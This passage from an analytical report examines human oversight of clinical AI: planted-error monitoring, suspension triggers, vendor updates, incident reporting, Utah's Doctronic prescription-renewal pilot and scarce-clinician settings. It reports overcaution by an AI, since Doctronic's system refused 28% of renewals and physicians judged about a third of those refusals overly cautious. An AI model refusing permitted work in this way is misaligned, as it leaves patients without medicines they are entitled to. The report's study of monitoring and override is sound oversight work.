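This review takes 100 hours at three minutes per draft. It also tends to overestimate the catch rate, because both clinicians can miss subtle errors, which then go uncounted. When the second clinician finds an error that has already reached a patient, somebody has to contact that patient the same day.

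Tracking patient outcomes doesn't rely on anyone reading drafts carefully, but serious harm is too rare to be a good monthly measure. Suppose one in 20 uncaught errors puts someone in hospital. The 80 errors would cause four admissions a month and the 16 errors about one. If the group's patients have 200 admissions a month for all reasons, chance alone commonly moves the total by 14 or so, which would hide a difference of about three.

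The group can learn more from an earlier outcome, such as how many patients received a drug at a dose too high for their latest kidney result. Ordinary software can check every renewal for this, although it misses errors that no simple rule can describe. If the count falls along with the override rate and reviewers still catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the developer is probably right.

### When to restrict, suspend and restore the system

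The group should decide how it will respond to bad results before it sees any. Otherwise, staff who depend on the assistant will be tempted to wait for another month's figures. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* recommends setting triggers in advance for retraining, restricting or withdrawing a tool, and Liu and Liu propose similar controls for individual actions.

However, the literature doesn't supply the thresholds. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found only one guideline among 39 sources, and that guideline offered limited advice on metrics and statistics. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, still leaves which metrics should trigger action to future research. The clinic group's triggers are therefore judgements, and might look like this.

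| Trigger | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory feed fails | Hold every draft for drugs that need a recent blood test | Software does this automatically and alerts the duty pharmacist |
| Reviewers catch fewer than 25 of 50 planted errors in a month | Give reviewers fewer drafts, and require a second approval for high-risk drugs | Medical director |
| Two serious errors of the same kind reach patients within a month | Suspend the assistant for the drugs involved | Duty pharmacist |
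| An order leaves without approval, or an untested version appears in the log | Suspend the assistant entirely | Duty pharmacist |
| Staff have found the cause, and the corrected version passes the original tests and new cases based on the failure | Restore the service in stages | Medical director, with the safety officer's written agreement |

The group can check how often a statistical trigger would raise a false alarm. If reviewers' true catch rate is 60%, they will catch fewer than 25 of 50 planted errors in about 6% of months, or roughly once every year and a half. If the true rate has fallen to 40%, the trigger has about a 90% chance of detecting the drop in a given month. A false alarm takes some extra staff time, so this is a reasonable balance.

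No such calculation is needed when an order leaves without approval. The override requirement rules this out, so one case proves that a control has failed.

The group could restore the service in stages, first running the assistant for a week without using its drafts, then having two reviewers check each of the next 1,000 drafts before returning to normal. The person who approves each stage shouldn't be the one whose budget is worse off while the assistant is off.

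None of this works unless someone is responsible for reading the results. *Healthcare AI Governance Needs Post Launch Control* recommends a named owner for each tool and a visible way for clinicians to raise concerns. A reviewer who notices three odd drafts in one morning may be the first to detect a faulty update, and should know whom to call.

### Updates the clinic group did not choose

The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of American healthcare organisations and companies, suggests contract terms for suppliers' updates in its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). Examples include 30 days' notice of ordinary changes and 72 hours' notice of security patches. The supplier would also provide detailed release notes and a test environment, and the customer could delay or reject an update, or get help rolling one back.

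A small clinic may lack the bargaining power to get all of this. Its vendor also can't guarantee access to an old version unless the model's developer keeps it available, and the right to reject an update is of little use without the old version.

Some updates arrive without notice, so the group should run the same 20 test cases every morning. Software can compare the assistant's decisions (renew, refuse or refer) with the expected ones. If an update makes the assistant fail one in ten cases of this kind, 20 cases have an 88% chance of revealing at least one failure. Answers also vary without an update, so a failure should be investigated but doesn't prove that an update occurred.

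If the supplier gives 72 hours' notice of a patch that the group can't refuse, two clinicians could mark all 775 cases in that time, which would take about 26 hours of work at two minutes per case. If only one clinician is available, the group could start with the 300 most dangerous cases, which would take ten hours. If none of them fail, the result would support a failure limit of 1% on those cases, provided they are independent. Until the rest are marked, staff could write renewals for blood thinners and other high-risk drugs themselves.

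If the new version passes, the group still has to repeat the planted-error test with that version's own mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* also recommends documented approval for model updates. If the new version fails and the old one is no longer available, the group has to suspend the assistant and follow its plan for handling requests by hand.

### How far practice falls short

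*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies described a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil doesn't give the review's title, authors or journal, so readers can't check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as a formal mechanism.

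The headline also overstates the finding, because a hospital may have had continuing oversight that its paper didn't describe. The journal may have limited the paper's length, the study may have ended soon after launch, or the arrangements may have been in a hospital policy that the researchers didn't think worth describing. Still, other hospitals can't learn from these papers how to run continuing oversight.

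Twelve studies is also a small number. Even if they were a random sample and every paper described its oversight fully, up to 22% of deployments could have a mechanism and it would still be plausible to find none in these 12.

Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey in Health Affairs in which 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked for bias. The US health department's technology office later reported that about four in five hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 evaluated or monitored it after implementation. That is much better than Yesil's headline suggests, but the hospitals were describing their own work, and a single check after launch is very different from monthly checks. The surveys also covered predictive models, and a hospital that knows how to monitor a sepsis score may have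 no method for checking generated text.

Hospitals' experience supports the concern that practice is uneven. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes a checklist that one NHS trust built from problems that recurred as it deployed AI, including gaps in safety, governance and monitoring. The trust drew mainly on a system that detects fractures. In Australia, the *3rd National Policy Roadmap* (2026) from AAAiH, a national alliance for AI in healthcare, says that surveillance of AI in routine use needs immediate priority and resources.

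Hospitals can't count on earlier research to make up for weak monitoring. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 devices had a link to a registered prospective trial, and only 3 had studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search may have missed some trials, but a hospital that wants to know whether a device benefits its patients will usually have to find out for itself.

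### Reporting incidents

American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused. Reporting malfunctions that harmed nobody is voluntary. These rules don't cover software that isn't legally a device, such as many AI scribes.

The safety reports that do arrive often lack detail. Handley and colleagues (2024) examined 429 reports to the FDA about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them (about 25%), while another 148 (34%) didn't contain enough information to tell. Many of those 148 would have been easier to judge if they had included the model version, input and output.

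Armoundas and Singh recommend a central registry where manufacturers, clinicians and patients can report errors by generative AI. They also want clear definitions of what counts as an error, and local boards to rule on disputed cases. Without shared definitions, a clinic that reports every wrong dose would look more dangerous than one that reports only deaths.

A low number of incident reports is as ambiguous as a low override rate. The clinic group's reviewers could report the 60 errors they catch each month as near misses, but they can't report the 40 they don't notice. If they checked less carefully and caught only 20, reports could fall to 20 while the number of errors reaching patients doubled to 80. The group should therefore read its incident reports alongside the planted-error results.

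A supplier needs the reports too, because it may be able to connect one clinic's error with similar errors elsewhere. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide suggests deadlines for suppliers to notify customers of incidents, such as 24 to 48 hours for security incidents, and says contracts shouldn't place limits on reporting safety events to regulators.

These arrangements often deal with patients last. Agyei's *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) proposes a framework that covers communication with patients and routes to redress as well as monitoring and investigation. For the patient who took the old dose, that would mean a clinician explaining what happened and how to complain or seek compensation. The group should also use its log to find all other patients whose renewals came from the same version and had the same fault, and contact them before they take any more of the drug.

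## Where no clinician is available to override

The clinic group's safeguards depend on its three reviewers, duty pharmacist and medical director. Some services use AI because they have no such staff. A screening team may have an X-ray machine but no radiologist, and someone confiding in a therapy chatbot at two in the morning usually has no clinician present. An override requirement is hardest to meet in these settings, where patients also have the fewest other ways to discover a mistake.

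### Three deployments in sub-Saharan Africa

Brown and Yamoah use three cases to support their principle of a guaranteed route to human review. They say that in all three, nobody has to tell patients about the software or review its results. Two of the cases don't involve generative AI, and the third may not either.

| Case | Kind of AI | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis screening in Tanzania | Software that scores chest X-rays; not generative | A 2014 accuracy study, a user study and a practical guide |
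| Eye and chest screening in Zambia | Software that classifies images; not generative | Two accuracy studies |
| Chatbot triage in Ghana | Unclear | A 2022 review of telemedicine |

CAD4TB, the software used in the Tanzanian study, scores each X-ray for signs of tuberculosis. In that 2014 study, by Breuninger and colleagues, its area under the curve was 0.84, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with tuberculosis would score higher than a randomly chosen person without it 84% of the time. Brown and Yamoah also cite a guide from the Stop TB Partnership, an international body, on using such software where trained readers are scarce. They conclude that a Tanzanian patient may get a result that no radiologist or clinical officer has checked. This is plausible, because the software is meant to replace the reader, and the World Health Organization has accepted that use in screening people aged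 15 and over since 2021. The guide is evidence that the software can be used this way, but not that staff at a particular clinic did so.

Brown and Yamoah point out that the accuracy studies from Zambia don't discuss whether patients knew about the eye software or could ask for a doctor. They then state as fact that patients had no formal way to find out about the software or ask for a doctor. An accuracy study has little reason to describe such arrangements, so the omission is weak evidence that they didn't exist. Brown and Yamoah also give no source for their claim that the software went into clinical use after the research.

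The Ghanaian case has the least support. It concerns chatbots, offered by mobile networks and health platforms, that ask about symptoms and recommend what to do. Brown and Yamoah name no product, and their only source for these chatbots is the telemedicine review. That review dates from 2022, so any chatbots it covers probably used older methods than today's language models.

Brown and Yamoah call their principles hypotheses, and their account of the three countries should be read with similar caution. They ask researchers to audit more deployments and find out whether human override is feasible in clinics with few resources.

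### When the mistake is to do nothing

Brown and Yamoah's test for buyers is whether anyone can stop an unreviewed output. This suits outputs that lead to an action, such as renewing a prescription. But when a false "no tuberculosis" result sends a patient home untreated, there is no action to stop. An override then has to start one, usually another test for the patient.

Suppose a team screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis. The software flags 1,000 people, including 90 of the 100. A sputum test, which looks for the bacteria, then clears most of the 910 people flagged wrongly. The other 10 people with tuberculosis are among the 9,000 who go home without a sputum test. They may infect their families, and they have no reason to doubt their negative result.

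The team can reduce these misses without a radiologist by lowering the score at which the software flags an X-ray. If the software then flags 2,000 people, including 96 with tuberculosis, it misses 4 cases instead of 10, but the team has to do 1,000 more sputum tests. Retesting a random 500 of the 9,000 people originally cleared would be much less useful, because it would find only about half a case on average. The team can also tell everyone with a clear result to come back if their cough continues, which costs almost nothing and gives patients a way to get another test even if they never suspect the software was wrong.

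### Prescription renewal in Utah

Utah's pilot with Doctronic has a much fuller public record. State and federal law don't technically allow an AI program to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled it didn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows the system to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The system verifies the patient's identity, checks a photo of the label or bottle against a prescription database, and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent tests.

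The original list of 192 drugs included both cetirizine, a hay fever tablet, and apixaban, a blood thinner, so a single agreement covered very different risks. The state has since removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Butalbital is a sedative used in headache tablets, and flecainide was one of the heart drugs tested in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial.

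Human review decreases in three phases, much as it does in Utah's Legion pilot. Here, physicians review renewals before release in the first phase, after release in the second, and in a monthly sample of 5–10% in the third. If the system handled 1,000 renewals a month in the third phase and 20 were unsafe, the physicians would see only one or two of the unsafe ones on average.

The first phase originally covered 250 patients across all drugs, so the system could have begun renewing blood thinners without review after handling mostly renewals of blood pressure tablets. The revised terms require 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs, and state approval before the next phase. By the rule of three, even 250 renewals without an error would be compatible with an error rate of up to 1.2%.

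The patient can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason, a pharmacist can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician, and the system must refer cases that are complex or contain conflicting information to a human. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the patient then sees a doctor from Doctronic's own telehealth service. A clinician is therefore available in Utah, unlike in the Ghanaian case.

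The automatic route depends on the information available to the system. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a critique in JAMA Internal Medicine by Jaiswal and colleagues, who found nothing in public documents to show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. Some drugs on the list, including levothyroxine for thyroid disease, require blood tests for safe use. A patient who doesn't know that a test is overdue can't tell the chatbot, so nothing prompts the system to refer the case.

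### What the Utah results show

Besides the 91% agreement in the first five months, Doctronic reports a figure of 97%. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician looked at the case when the first wanted more information, and the 97% counts every renewal that either of them found appropriate. The second review could only raise the figure, because no second physician checked the renewals that the first had approved. If a second physician had checked those and objected to 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the renewals.

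Some disagreement between reviewers and an AI system is normal. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, says that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other, though this doesn't rule out mistakes that the reviewers and the system share.

The system declined to renew prescriptions in 28% of cases, and physicians called 31% of those decisions overly cautious. That is about nine in every 100 requests. An unnecessary referral takes some of the patient's time in Utah, where a doctor is available, but in a place with no doctor, those nine patients would go without their drug.

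Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The state says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer cases. That may be difficult to achieve, because each referral may take up physician time that the fee doesn't cover. A renewal costs the patient $4, and Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients whom the AI doesn't clear can get a free video visit.

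Nonalgorithmic reports later, less favorable figures for January to September 2026, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. That share is much smaller than the 72% of cases in which the AI recommended renewal earlier, but the two figures may not be comparable because some patients fail the identity check or give up. In 13 renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. If they reviewed fewer than 600 renewals, that is more than 2%.

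No public evidence shows serious harm to patients. Earlier in the year, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that it lacked robust evidence of benefits. An outside team had found weaknesses when users deliberately tried to defeat the system. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* had criticized the lack of plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one, but according to Nonalgorithmic it relies on 10 volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor.

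In August the pilot was still in its first phase. Its 12-month term ended in October, and the state says it has to decide whether to continue. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open in mid-November, which suggests that the state extended the pilot. Utah has therefore mostly tested supervised renewal so far. The results don't show how safe the system would be without supervision.

### Handover from a chatbot to a person

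Most consumer chatbots have no clinician on call. Williams and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that about half of users who report an ongoing mental health condition turn to language models for help. Some states, such as Illinois, restrict AI therapy, but people can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot.

The usual safeguard detects a crisis and points the user to help elsewhere. Williams and colleagues cite evaluations in which models missed warning signs, failed to escalate or gave overly permissive replies. Developers have fixed some of the worst failures, but many widely used models still overlook subtler signs of suicidal thinking.

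That evidence covers what the model writes, not whether the user then reached a person. Suppose 100 users are in crisis. The chatbot recognises 80 of them and gives each a phone number. Of those 80, 40 call and 32 get through. The chatbot would score 80% on a test of its replies, although only 32% of the users spoke to anyone.

Thirty-six users would get through if the developer improved detection from 80 users to 90. If it instead left detection at 80 but connected users directly, so that three-quarters went ahead rather than half, 48 would get through. But a direct connection requires night staff, which many free chatbots don't have.

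With the crisis service's consent, a developer can measure the whole handover by having trained testers pose as users and timing how long each waits to reach a person. It could also ask real users later whether they got help. Neither method would detect slow harms such as growing dependence.

### When the alternative is no care

The best argument against mandatory review is that it can cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose a district uses software to screen 10,000 people for tuberculosis, and its only clinician has 40 hours to review the results, enough for 1,200 at two minutes each. If the district accepts only reviewed results, the other 8,800 people go unscreened. About 88 of them have tuberculosis, and the software alone would have flagged 79. Among the 1,200 reviewed, about 12 have tuberculosis and the software misses about one, so the rule would find at most one extra patient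 while leaving those 79 undetected.

The calculation depends on the assumption that patients would otherwise get no care. In Utah, patients can see their own doctor or pay $39 for a Doctronic video visit. Doctronic argues in its proposal that all but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. It adds that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Both points are relevant because it would be unfair to compare software with an ideal consultation that few patients get.

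But a refill can also prompt a useful visit. Alan Smith, who chairs the medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's history or situation has changed after six months. The pilot limits how many renewals a patient can have before seeing a clinician, which preserves some of those visits. The American College of Physicians (2026) has urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

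The case for requiring an override depends on who is harmed by errors. A wealthy patient who doubts a result can pay for a second opinion, but a patient in a remote village may have no other clinic, no money for the journey and no idea that software read the X-ray. Brown and Yamoah object that protection now depends on whether a patient happens to know about the AI. They add, correctly, that better accuracy won't fix this, because fewer people would need recourse but those who did would still have none. A temporary service may also become permanent if a health ministry sees it as a reason not to recruit clinicians.

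The tuberculosis example is a good reason not to require a clinician to approve every result where patients would otherwise get nothing, but it doesn't justify refusing review on request, which takes far less time than approving every result. Brown and Yamoah's minimum is therefore reasonable wherever patients can reach a clinician by phone. Where they can't, banning the software could do more harm than its errors, and the programme should rely on further tests and close monitoring until it can provide a phone line.

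### Options when clinicians are scarce

Suppose the clinic group opened a rural service with the same 10,000 monthly requests and 100 significant errors, but no local reviewers. The assistant could renew prescriptions on its own, or the group could try the following options.

| Option | Clinician time per month | Effect on the 100 errors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote reviewers approve every draft | 333 hours | 60 caught before release | Needs a reliable connection, full records and money |
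| Delayed review of everything | 333 hours | 60 found, some after the patient has taken the drug | Too late for harm that comes quickly |
| Review of a random 10% before release | 33 hours | About 6 caught | Misses most individual errors |
| Blood test before renewing certain drugs | Little | Catches doses that the result shows to be wrong | Misses other errors, and the patient has to travel |
| Review when a patient asks | 33 hours | About 12 caught | Misses errors that patients don't suspect |
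| Low-risk drugs only | None | 10 errors reach patients | 6,000 requests get no service |

The row for patients' requests is based on 2% of patients, or 200 people, asking for a review. Each review takes 10 minutes instead of two, because the reviewer has to talk to the patient. That comes to 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours.

Suppose also that 20 of the 100 errors are wrong refusals and 80 are unsafe renewals. Half of the wrongly refused patients ask for a review, but only two of the 80 patients with unsafe renewals do. Even if reviewers correct all 12 of these errors, 78 unsafe renewals still go ahead. The random sample takes the same time to review and catches six errors instead of 12, but about five of the six are unsafe renewals.

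The group could catch more errors in those 33 hours by choosing which drafts to review. If the 1,000 drafts for the most dangerous drugs contained 40 of the errors, reviewers who catch 60% of errors would stop 24 of them. Patients would still need a way to ask for review.

The choice between remote approval and delayed review should depend on how quickly an error would cause harm. A wrong dose of a cholesterol drug usually leaves time for someone to phone the patient the following week, but a wrong dose of a blood thinner may not.

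In its riskier pilots, Utah limits what the AI may do and requires full review. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Utah opened the first state-regulated path for an AI system to issue initial prescriptions, for acne, and that doctors must review every case. The company involved, Nolla Health, may treat only mild cases with approved topical drugs. This is a cautious start, but it saves little clinician time and wouldn't work where there are no clinicians.

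### What a patient needs to use an override

A patient can't ask for a human review without knowing that software made the decision. Utah requires Doctronic to disclose this before discussing a renewal, explain how to complain, and have the patient acknowledge the notice. The refill page on Doctronic's website is less clear. It offers a review by "our AI doctor" and also mentions having "a doctor" review the patient's medications. Both reviews may happen during the first phase, but a patient could easily be unsure which doctor made the decision.

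Brown and Yamoah want the notice to suit the patient's language and literacy. They would accept a few words from a health worker or a short statement on a phone screen, and prefer either to a long consent form.

The patient also needs to understand what a mistake could mean for them. A warning that AI can be wrong applies to every request, so it gives nobody a particular reason to ask. "Tell us if you have had a kidney test since your last renewal" is more useful because it describes a situation the patient can recognise. A tuberculosis patient needs to hear that a clear X-ray doesn't rule out the disease.

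When a patient asks for a physician, somebody has to answer in a language the patient speaks and before the tablets run out. The rate of such requests among Utah's patients will be informative, but the agreement makes it a benchmark only from the second phase. A very low rate could mean that patients are content or that they can't find the button for requesting a physician.

Patients who are harmed also need someone to be accountable to them. According to Jaiswal and colleagues, Doctronic's terms capped damages, required individual arbitration and denied that the service created a physician–patient relationship. The state now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry insurance or self-insure. But the original agreement also exempted Doctronic's system from the usual duty to keep medical records and give patients access to them. Without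 a record, a patient may struggle to show that the system never asked about a blood test.

The clinic group could check all this by phoning 20 patients one week after their renewals. It would ask each patient who made the decision, what would have made them question it and whom they would have contacted, and then have them try the number.
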